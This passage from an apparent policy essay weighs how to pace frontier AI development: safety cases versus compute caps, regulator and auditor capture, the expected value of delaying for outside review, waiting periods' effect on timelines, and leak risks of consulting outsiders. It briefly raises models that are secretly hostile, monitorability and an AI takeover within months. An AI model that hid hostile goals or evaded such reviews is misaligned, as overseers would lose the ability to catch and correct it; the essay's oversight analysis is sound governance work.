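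The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that governments shouldn't rely on safety cases to control its pace. Lifland repeats that position in his reply to Amodei. He doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls about blocking models, given how poor the science of risk assessment is. He would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can count chips, but a dispute about whether a model is secretly hostile could last for months, and the company would have the most data and the best-paid people to argue its side.

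Lifland also doesn't expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. If he is right, an honest safety case for a very capable model would fail for years, and a regulator who kept accepting safety cases for such models would be accepting bad ones. He would prefer to pause AI research now and negotiate an international slowdown.

A limit on computing power has weaknesses too. It applies equally to careful and reckless projects, and better algorithms let a company do more with the same chips, so the limit would need to fall over time. The dozen people also can't use it to judge whether this model is fit to write its successor's training code. Somebody still has to decide when to relax the limit, which brings back the argument about safety.

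The two approaches are more compatible than the dispute suggests. A cap or waiting period can slow everyone without requiring proof from anyone, and a company could still need an approved safety case before taking a dangerous step. Lifland supports Amodei's waiting period but wants a longer one. He also thinks the government should be able to block models, despite the "many huge problems" he sees with that, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

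The manufacturer of thalidomide had to show Kelsey that the drug was safe, and its evidence was poor. She didn't have to prove that it was dangerous. A regulator can recognise a poor argument without a complete theory of what a good one would look like, as METR did in its May review. Putting the burden of proof on the applicant will stop some harmless projects, but when a step can't be reversed, that is usually better than approving a harmful one.

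### Captured regulators

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that big companies welcome rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't. It has some merit, since mandatory tests and embedded evaluators would take up a much larger share of a small firm's budget. Limiting the rules to frontier models would address most of this concern, because a company that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for an evaluator.

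The opposite danger is that an agency comes to see things as the industry does. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they understood the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would also be tempted to rely on the industry, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them or might want to.

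Evaluators are under similar pressure. OpenAI has to approve the individual Transluce staff who work on its premises, and any evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be polite. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. METR takes no payment for its work at Anthropic, and neither does Transluce at OpenAI, which helps. OpenAI also has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

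An experiment on pollution audits suggests that changing who picks the auditor helps even more. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

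Chimney emissions are easier to measure than AI models, and India has many more pollution auditors than the world has people who can inspect a training run. But the main change would be simple to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign each company an evaluator and sometimes send a second one to repeat the work. The dozen people could do a version of this without a law by asking a third party to choose their evaluator.

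### Arbitrary refusals

A government with the power to stop a training run could abuse that power. It might punish a company that had criticised it, favour a rival whose owner it liked, or demand changes to a model's political opinions as a condition of approval. Amodei therefore wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions.

Honest officials will also refuse good projects by mistake. In the worked example from the discussion of the unilateralist's curse, each judge wrongly rejected a good action 16% of the time. If a beneficial model needed approval from five people who made independent errors at that rate, it would get all five approvals only 42% of the time. A scheme with many steps could therefore do a lot of harm by blocking good projects, even if every official acted in good faith.

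That figure assumes that a refusal is final. In medicine it usually isn't, because a company can do another study and apply again. If every wrongly refused project got one more hearing, and the new evidence made the second judgement independent of the first, each stage would pass about 97% of good projects, and all five stages would pass about 88%. Harmful projects would also get a second hearing, which would raise their chance of passing a single stage from 16% to about 29%, although they would still have to pass the other four. An applicant should therefore have to bring evidence that the agency hasn't seen, as a team should before it votes again on something it has rejected.

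Other safeguards come from ordinary administrative law. The agency would have to give written reasons by a fixed date, submitting them to a court if they were too sensitive to publish. It could refuse permission only on grounds listed in the law, such as inadequate monitoring, and different officials would hear the appeal. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could ask a judge to order a decision but couldn't treat the delay as permission.

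These rules would not stop a government determined to misuse the power. But such a government can already do a good deal of damage with its existing powers, and it used one of them in June. The dozen people have no such rules to follow if they decide to go ahead. They don't have to give anyone their reasons, and nobody can appeal the decision.

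## What delay costs and when it is worth paying

Every kind of consultation takes time. While the team waits for an answer, patients go without new treatments and rivals keep working. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the team could learn and what it would then do differently.

### Why waiting has a value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a choice between building on wild land and leaving it alone. Building is permanent, and people will later learn more about what each use of the land is worth. A planner would ordinarily average the possible gains and losses, and build if the average is positive. Arrow and Fisher showed that this method makes building look too attractive, even to someone who doesn't mind risk, because it omits the value of being able to decide later. People can still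 build next year on land they leave wild this year, using what they learn in the meantime.

Claude Henry, a French economist, reached the same conclusion that year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too often.

Waiting has this value only if the new information could change the decision. A review only delays a team that would go ahead whatever the reviewers found. The information also has to arrive during the wait. If the team can learn how the model behaves as a researcher only by letting it do some research, the team would learn more from a small, reversible trial than from waiting.

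Keeping a choice open can also cost money. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper in which RAND advises the US government to spend money now on preserving its options, for instance on technology for verifying future agreements. RAND's reason is that nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go.

### What a review is worth

Suppose that using the new model to build its successor has a 95% chance of gaining the world 100 and a 5% chance of losing it 1,000. Acting at once has an expected value of

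0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

An outside review would catch 60% of the bad cases and wrongly stop 10% of the good ones. If the team acts only when the review raises no alarm, the expected value is

0.95 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 65.5.

The review is therefore worth 20.5, because it prevents an expected loss of 30 but gives up an expected gain of 9.5. If each month of delay loses the team 10, the team should be willing to wait about two months for the review. Even a perfect review would be worth only 50, so on these figures no review could justify a delay of more than five months.

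After an alarm, the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 24%, and going ahead would have an expected value of −164. An impatient team might still be tempted to dismiss an alarm because about three in four would be false.

The value of the same review depends heavily on how dangerous the step seemed beforehand.

| Chance of disaster before the review | Acting at once | Acting only if there is no alarm | Longest delay worth accepting |
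|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 85.1 | None |
| 5% | 45 | 65.5 | About two months |
| 10% | −10 | 41 | About four months |
| 20% | −120 | −8 | None |

If the chance of a bad case is 1% before the review, an alarm is so likely to be false that the team should go ahead anyway. At 20%, the team should refuse even if the review raises no alarm, because it misses too many bad cases. The review is most useful between these levels, when the decision is close.

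So a team that thinks the risk is 1% will see no point in a review, while outsiders who think it is 5% would wait two months for one. The team's estimate is probably too optimistic, for the reasons behind the unilateralist's curse, so the team shouldn't rely on it alone when deciding whether to ask anyone else.

The size of the possible loss matters too. If a disaster meant a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, with the same original 5% risk, the expected value of acting after a clean review would be about −115. The team would then need a much better review or a safer plan.

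### When a rival might go first

Now suppose a rival might take the same gamble, without a review, before the team's review ends. If it does, the world gets the rival's gamble, worth 45, and the team's review adds nothing. If the chance of this is *s*, the review is worth (1 − *s*) × 20.5. At 50%, that is about 10, roughly the loss from one month's delay.

The chance that a rival moves first usually grows with time. If it is 20% a month and waiting costs 10 a month, a one-month review is worth 16.4 and costs 10, while a two-month review is worth only 13.1 and costs 20. A quick review can therefore make sense in a race where a slow one doesn't, as long as the rival doesn't hear about the consultation and speed up.

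Delay is a worse deal for the company than for the public. Suppose that whoever goes first keeps the whole gain, everyone shares the harm, and the company could preempt its rival by acting now. Waiting is then worth 65.5 to the company if the rival holds back and −50 if it doesn't. Once the chance that the rival goes first is above about 18%, the company does better by skipping the review, although at that point the review is still worth nearly 17 to the world. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* reaches a similar result in a different way, finding that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors should be willing to accept even higher risks.

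All of this assumes that the rival's step replaces the team's. If each company's model could fail in its own way, a rival's reckless launch wouldn't make the team's model safer. The world would also gain less from a second launch, so the case for reviewing it could even be stronger.

### How long consultation takes

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study for the evaluator METR, measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

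At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months. The table applies this to consultations described earlier.

| Consultation | Time | Growth in time horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| First recommendations from AGMAI, the mathematicians' advisory group | 8 days | 1.05 times |
| FDA's time to object to a first human trial | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| Expert elicitation, including preparation | 4 weeks to over 5 months | 1.2 to 2.8 times |
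| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.6 times |
| Apollo's assignment at OpenAI, as planned | 4 months | 2.2 times |
| Irish assembly on abortion, from the chair's appointment to the report | 11 months | 8 times |
| The same process up to the referendum | almost 22 months | nearly 70 times |

The growth rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

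What the growth means for real work is less clear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with new data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's measure gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam says the gap is widening. So a horizon eight times as long doesn't mean eight times as much useful research, let alone eight times as much danger.

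The team's model doesn't improve while outsiders study it, but AI progress elsewhere affects what rivals can do and how soon the advice goes out of date. An elicitation about the model would probably still be useful after a month, but an assembly that took eleven months would report on a model the company had long since replaced.

### What a waiting period would do

Two analyses estimate how much later powerful AI would arrive under Anthropic's 14-day wait, or under the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law. Lifland estimates the delay to an AI that matches the best people at AI research, which would fully automate that research, and to an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence, a later milestone.

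| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays differ from the length of the wait because research continues during it. As Gould and Bostock explain, the company keeps using its best deployed model, which is only slightly behind the new one, so it loses little at first. But slightly slower research makes the next model late, and that model must wait too, so the delay grows with each generation.

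As a simplified example, suppose that AI does all the research, that research speed is proportional to the ability of the model doing it, and that this ability doubles every 3.6 months. If researchers always have to use a model that is two months old, the monthly growth rate *g* falls from 0.193 to about 0.144, the solution of *g* = 0.193 × e^(−2*g*). Each doubling then takes 4.8 months. The resulting delay is 1.2 months after one doubling, less than the two-month wait, but almost five months after four doublings.

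The length of the delay depends on the milestone, so the two analyses don't contradict each other. The same 14-day rule delays the first milestone by two weeks and superintelligence by more than five weeks. The first milestone probably matters more to the dozen people, because that is when their staff could stop understanding the research. Gould and Bostock chose the last milestone to test a hope Amodei expressed in September, that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year.

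Häggström's figure of 84 days for six generations of models is higher than the modelled 37 days because he assumed, in Anthropic's favour, that no progress happens during each wait. He meant his estimate scornfully, but the modelling suggests it was still too generous.

These figures are all imprecise. Lifland's are medians from wide ranges, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The analyses also aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's own model. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether research results have real value. That change alone delayed the projected arrival of AI able to do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, far more than any of the waiting periods would.

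Delaying one stage may achieve even less. Anthropic has put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. In Lifland's forecasting model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Several proposals would slow progress more:

- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for AI research.
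- Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit research on capabilities to 15% of a company's computing power. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably still not enough.
- elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine the two, because a cap works immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

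But a waiting period can be worthwhile even if it hardly changes when superintelligence arrives. A 14-day wait gives outsiders time to examine this model before it works on its successor. In the worked example, the review is worth 20.5 because it might stop a bad decision, whatever happens to the overall pace. If nobody examines the model during the wait, or if no finding could change the decision, the team loses 14 days and gains nothing.

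annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, designs the wait around testing. The developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, because some problems in more capable models take longer to appear. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for instance if a harmful model was already causing damage and the new one could counter it. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, which lets staff use the new model for other work straight away.

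A panel that already knew the subject could meet remotely within ten days. A 90-day wait would be just long enough for an eleven-week study like METR's, or for an expert elicitation if the questions and experts were ready in advance.

### Benefits postponed

The case against delay starts with people who are dying now. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's answer to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book: "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if superintelligence could greatly lengthen their lives.

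Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The dozen people may be close to the point where he would pause.

A rough calculation shows how many deaths a short delay could allow on his view. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, which is about the most favourable assumption possible for speed, about 6 million people would die because of a 37-day delay. That equals the expected deaths from a 1 in 1,300 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. A 126-day delay would lead to about 21 million deaths, equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 390. A delay that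 reduced the risk of extinction by more than the equivalent chance would save lives on balance, even counting only people alive today.

People who also care about future generations should accept much longer delays, because extinction would prevent all those later lives, while a delay would only postpone some benefits for them. In a note at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse this view too, but left it out because the paper was already long. He adds that nobody should choose a timeline based on the paper's considerations alone.

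Another objection is that a long pause might itself be irreversible. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI has advanced so fast because investment keeps growing. If a pause frightened investors away, progress would depend on gradual improvements in computer chips, and restarting the boom would be difficult. This challenges the main assumption behind option value, that a team can wait now and act later. The worry is plausible for an industry-wide pause, but much less so for a few weeks' review of one model.

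A company may be able to do a good deal for safety without slowing down at all. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that can take computing power for safety research from either its customers or its capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but also exposes the world to each level of risk for longer. With Gan's baseline figures, an early burst of safety research using computing power taken from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule tested that also slows capabilities research. These figures depend on safety research being as effective as the model assumes.

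### Leads lost, and too little time gained

A company or country that delays might also lose its lead. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which matters more than a few months of research and which the United States would keep while it slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that slower American progress would also hold China back somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from.

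That helps a government more than it helps the dozen people, whose nearest rival may be another American company with similar resources. If they wait alone, they could fall behind within weeks. A rule that made every American company wait would remove most of that risk, which is why Amodei wants such a law.

Häggström thinks neither the benefits of superintelligence nor a lead over competitors justifies continuing to build it. In *full speed ahead*, he calls Bostrom's and Amodei's arguments for building it "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85. He wants the driver to stop. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do, since he believes anyone on course to destroy the world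 should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

Others want much more time for different reasons. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland wants an international slowdown because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's standards of caution "woefully inadequate" and agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

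If these critics are right that making superintelligence safe will take years, every waiting period now available is far too short. But the dozen people on the team have a narrower decision to make this month, and a short review is compatible with both sides of the dispute. Bostrom's argument allows for a brief pause at about this stage, and Häggström would object only to the team's plan to resume afterwards.

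## Leaks and consultation in secret

Even a two-week review means telling people outside the company something that rivals would like to know. Leakage is the escape of secret information, such as methods, model weights or plans, through the people a team consults. The danger is real, but a team can also use it as an excuse to consult nobody. How serious the danger is depends on what could leak, how likely a leak is and who could use the information.

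### Four things that can leak

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it. It distinguishes the hazards of detailed data, such as a bomb's blueprint, from those of a general idea. Just learning that something is possible can be enough for a well-prepared rival.

At a minimum, the dozen people would reveal that their model exists and can speed up research. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives an example of how rivals respond to such news. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

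Silence can reveal the same fact. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb. If ten well-known safety researchers all cancelled their plans to visit the same company, a rival could infer the reason.

The team's methods are more valuable, because a rival could copy them and save months of work, but reviewers sometimes need to see them to judge whether a model is safe. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists this kind of exposure among the risks of joint safety research, along with the risk of helping one side's AI more than the other's. But a lead may be hard to protect anyway. Bostrom suggests that secrets may leak faster as the technological gap grows, and that a country might be unable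 to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. If the same is true of AI, a company that rushes ahead in secret gains little lasting advantage and brings dangerous models closer for everybody.

A thief who copied the weights would have the whole model and could strip out its safeguards. But advisers don't need the weights, and even evaluators can usually test a model on the company's own computers. The risk of theft is therefore mainly a reason for good security, whether or not the team consults anyone.

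The last kind of leak reveals the team's intentions. A rival who heard that the team was about to use its model for research might hurry to do the same. A leaked plan for a pivotal act could provoke a much worse reaction. A company or government that expected somebody to shut down its AI projects would have a strong reason to act first, perhaps with sabotage or an untested model of its own. It might do so even if the team had already dropped the plan.

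### Why knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

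The teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. If every team's skill is public, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the best two teams. The leader can set its safety level no higher than Δ/*e*, because more precautions would tempt the second team to cut its own and overtake. A leader that knows a rival is close behind therefore takes almost no precautions.

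The table gives the chance of disaster when *e* is 1 and *µ* is 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

The dozen people already know roughly how good they are, so a leak about their progress would move the race from the second row towards the third. That would raise the risk by up to nine percentage points with one rival, but by less than one point with four, because a race with four rivals is already so dangerous that the extra information makes little difference.

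Openness can also help in this model when the teams are less hostile. If *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 1, two teams that know only their own skill have a 56% chance of disaster, and making everybody's skill public reduces it to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. A company can prove to its rivals that it is waiting without revealing how capable its AI is.

Ding studies a company that has found evidence of a danger and can warn the people who would defend against it. A rival sees the warning too, and may infer that the company is ahead. In his model, the rival often speeds up after only some of the warnings. If it sped up after every warning, the most advanced companies would keep quiet, and the remaining warnings would come mostly from companies that weren't worth chasing.

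He also finds that if a company's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, the warnings it chooses to give reduce the total risk, even after allowing for the rival's faster research. The company itself suffers if its rival speeds up, so it would stay silent if a warning did more harm than good. The result may not hold if somebody pays companies to give warnings. It comes from a simplified model, but it suggests that fear of alerting a rival isn't always a good reason for silence.

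### How likely is a leak?

Suppose everybody who knows a secret has the same small chance of leaking it each month, and that one person's leak doesn't depend on another's. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − exp(−rate × people × time).

If we assume, for illustration, that each person has a 0.5% chance of leaking a secret each month, the chance of a leak is 5% for ten people over one month and 95% for 150 people over four months.

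Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar formula to estimate how long large conspiracies could last. He calculated leak rates from three that were exposed: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the FBI's use of bad forensic science, and the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The rates ranged from about 4 in a million to 250 in a million per person per year. The illustrative rate is around 240 times the highest of these. At that highest rate, a group of 150 people would have only about a 1% chance of a leak in four months.

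Grimes calculates the chance that at least one person leaks in a given unit of time and uses that as the rate for the whole group, instead of multiplying the rate per person by the number of people. The two methods give similar results for small groups with low rates, but for the 150 people his gives 88% if the unit is a month and 28% if it is a year. The answer shouldn't depend on the unit, so multiplying is better here.

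Grimes's data have larger problems. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three secrets came out and nobody knows how many others never did, which would make the estimated rates too high. But Grimes counted far too many people, which would make the rates too low. For the surveillance programme, he used the agency's entire staff of 30,000. If only 300 people had known about it, his method would have given a rate 100 times as high.

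Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, adds that the data include no groups of ten or twenty people, the size most relevant to a team choosing advisers. He also found a mistake in the calculus for groups that shrink over time. Grimes (2016) fixed it in *Correction* without changing his results for groups of constant size. Grimes's original study doesn't provide a reliable rate for an advisory panel. A team could instead check whether its plans would change if the rate were ten times lower, which would reduce the 5% to 0.5% and the 95% to 26%.

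The formula also leaves out the people who already know. If only the dozen people know about their model, adding ten advisers for a month raises the chance of a leak from 6% to 10%. If 200 employees know, the same ten advisers raise it from 63% to 65%. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason for a company that has told hundreds of its own staff to refuse to tell ten outsiders.

Leaks aren't independent either, since one hacked email account could expose a whole panel. Some people are also much more careful than others. The formula counts a hint over dinner the same as a copy of the training methods, and it doesn't measure how much harm either would do. In the worked example, an outside review was worth 20.5 on a scale where success was worth 100. If the chance of a leak were 5%, the leak would have to do more than 410 points of harm to outweigh the review. At 95%, 22 points would be enough. Secrecy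 is therefore a weak reason to avoid a small, quick consultation, but a strong reason not to share details with a large group for months.

### What secrecy did to the advice in 1945

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, set up the Interim Committee to advise on the atomic bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists the committee's members, who included senior officials, the leaders of wartime research and Byrnes, the future Secretary of State. Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, all physicists on the project, formed its scientific panel. The committee also heard from four industrialists whose companies had worked on the project. On 1 June it concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning.

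Compton told his staff in Chicago about this the next day. Nine days later, seven of them produced a dissent, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware. They expected that a surprise attack would destroy the trust countries would need to agree on limits to nuclear weapons. They proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

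Franck and colleagues also argued that secrecy could protect the American lead for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. They thought other countries might catch up in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. If no agreement was possible, they thought it might be better to hold off using the bomb for a while, so that other countries would have to start "on the basis of guesswork".

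James Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see Stimson. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that Compton attached a critical note and that Stimson may never have read the report. Military censors later inked out one sentence and weakened another, which had warned against leaving the decision to "military tacticians alone".

On 16 June the Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. But its four physicists could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The committee confirmed its decision on 21 June. One member, Ralph Bard of the Navy, changed his mind within a week and asked for Japan to be warned.

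In July Leo Szilard, one of the seven Chicago dissenters, and 69 colleagues signed the petition about surrender terms, but it never reached Truman. Saunders writes that it went to Byrnes for delivery, but the project's records show that it went through Compton and General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The Chicago scientists disagreed among themselves much more than the panel's advice suggested. In a poll of 150 of them that July, 23 wanted to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way. Another 69 chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, an answer vague enough that both sides could cite it as support. Most of the others preferred a demonstration in America or no use at all.

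Secrecy narrowed the advice mainly by limiting who could give it. Everyone the committee heard from worked for the government, the project or its contractors, and no committee member was a specialist on Japan. The panel's physicists admitted that they had no special competence in politics or military affairs, but there were few others to ask. The dissenters couldn't go to Congress or the newspapers, so they had to send their objections through officials who disagreed with them.

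Meanwhile, spies at Los Alamos were passing the bomb's design to Moscow. The secrecy worked better against American citizens than against the Soviet Union, the rival it was most important to keep out. Wider advice might still not have changed the decision, because Truman's advisers badly wanted to end the war. But they would have had to explain to people who didn't already agree with them why they rejected a demonstration of the bomb.

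### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), which summarises the newspaper's story, reports that the company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation.

The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, replied with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also quotes their posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him no further details.

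Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI models can still be monitored. The letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. On 9 October OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't say what they had shared.

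Without that detail, outsiders can't tell who is right. If the researchers passed on valuable training methods, almost any company would have objected. If they gave METR facts about the incident it was investigating, OpenAI punished them for helping a review it had requested. In either case, other employees have learned that talking to an approved evaluator can get them fired, and they don't know what they are allowed to say. The researchers warned that the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to speak freely. A company that wants useful outside advice should tell its staff in writing what they may share, and have someone other than their managers judge any alleged breach.

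### Ways to tell people less

A team can often get advice without revealing much. People deciding how much risk is acceptable need to know the likely harms and benefits, but not how the model works. The team could hide its real question among nine invented ones, so that nobody it consulted would know which was real. This suits a citizens' assembly or a stakeholder panel, which would otherwise be too large to trust with a secret.

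Whoever simplifies the question can also bias it. When Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, he called the city "an important Japanese Army base". A panel that had heard only that description in advance might well have approved the bombing. At least one outsider with full access should check the question before anyone else answers it.

This is a simple form of tiered disclosure, in which a few people see everything and a larger group sees a summary. At the illustrative rate, if three people see the methods and another 30 see only an outline, there is about a 1.5% chance that the methods leak within a month and about a 15% chance that at least the outline does. Ding's model also gives some support, since adding a narrower, confidential channel makes a rival less likely to speed up after each public warning. But the larger group has to trust the smaller one, so the team shouldn't choose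 all three people who see the methods.

Specialists who have to check facts need more detail, and they could read the documents on the company's premises without taking copies. In 2016 the German government let members of parliament read drafts of a trade agreement between the European Union and the United States under similar rules, for two hours at a time and without phones. Greenpeace published 248 pages of the drafts three months later. A reading room makes a long technical document harder to copy, but readers can still remember its main point. Two hours is also too short to find a flaw that the authors missed.

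Telling advisers less can also protect them. Bostrom describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which people become targets because of what they know. An adviser who has seen a frontier developer's methods would interest spies and rival companies for years.

The public can't judge a secret process, so the team could promise to publish the advice, including any dissent, on a fixed date when the details would no longer help a rival. This may make advisers more guarded, though. Bostrom cites a study that found members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts would become public, even with a five-year delay. Advisers could avoid this problem by giving their opinions anonymously, as in a Delphi study.

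Publishing the reasons after an irreversible decision is too late to change the outcome. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the Franck Report in 1946, the year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Still, people have more reason to think a decision through carefully if they know others will read their reasons.

### Secrecy as cover for a seizure of power

An honest team can use secrecy to protect the public from the team's rivals, but a team that wanted power for itself would ask for the same secrecy and give the same reasons. Bostrom, who takes information hazards more seriously than most people, warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that for many insiders, access to classified information "is the chief source of their power".

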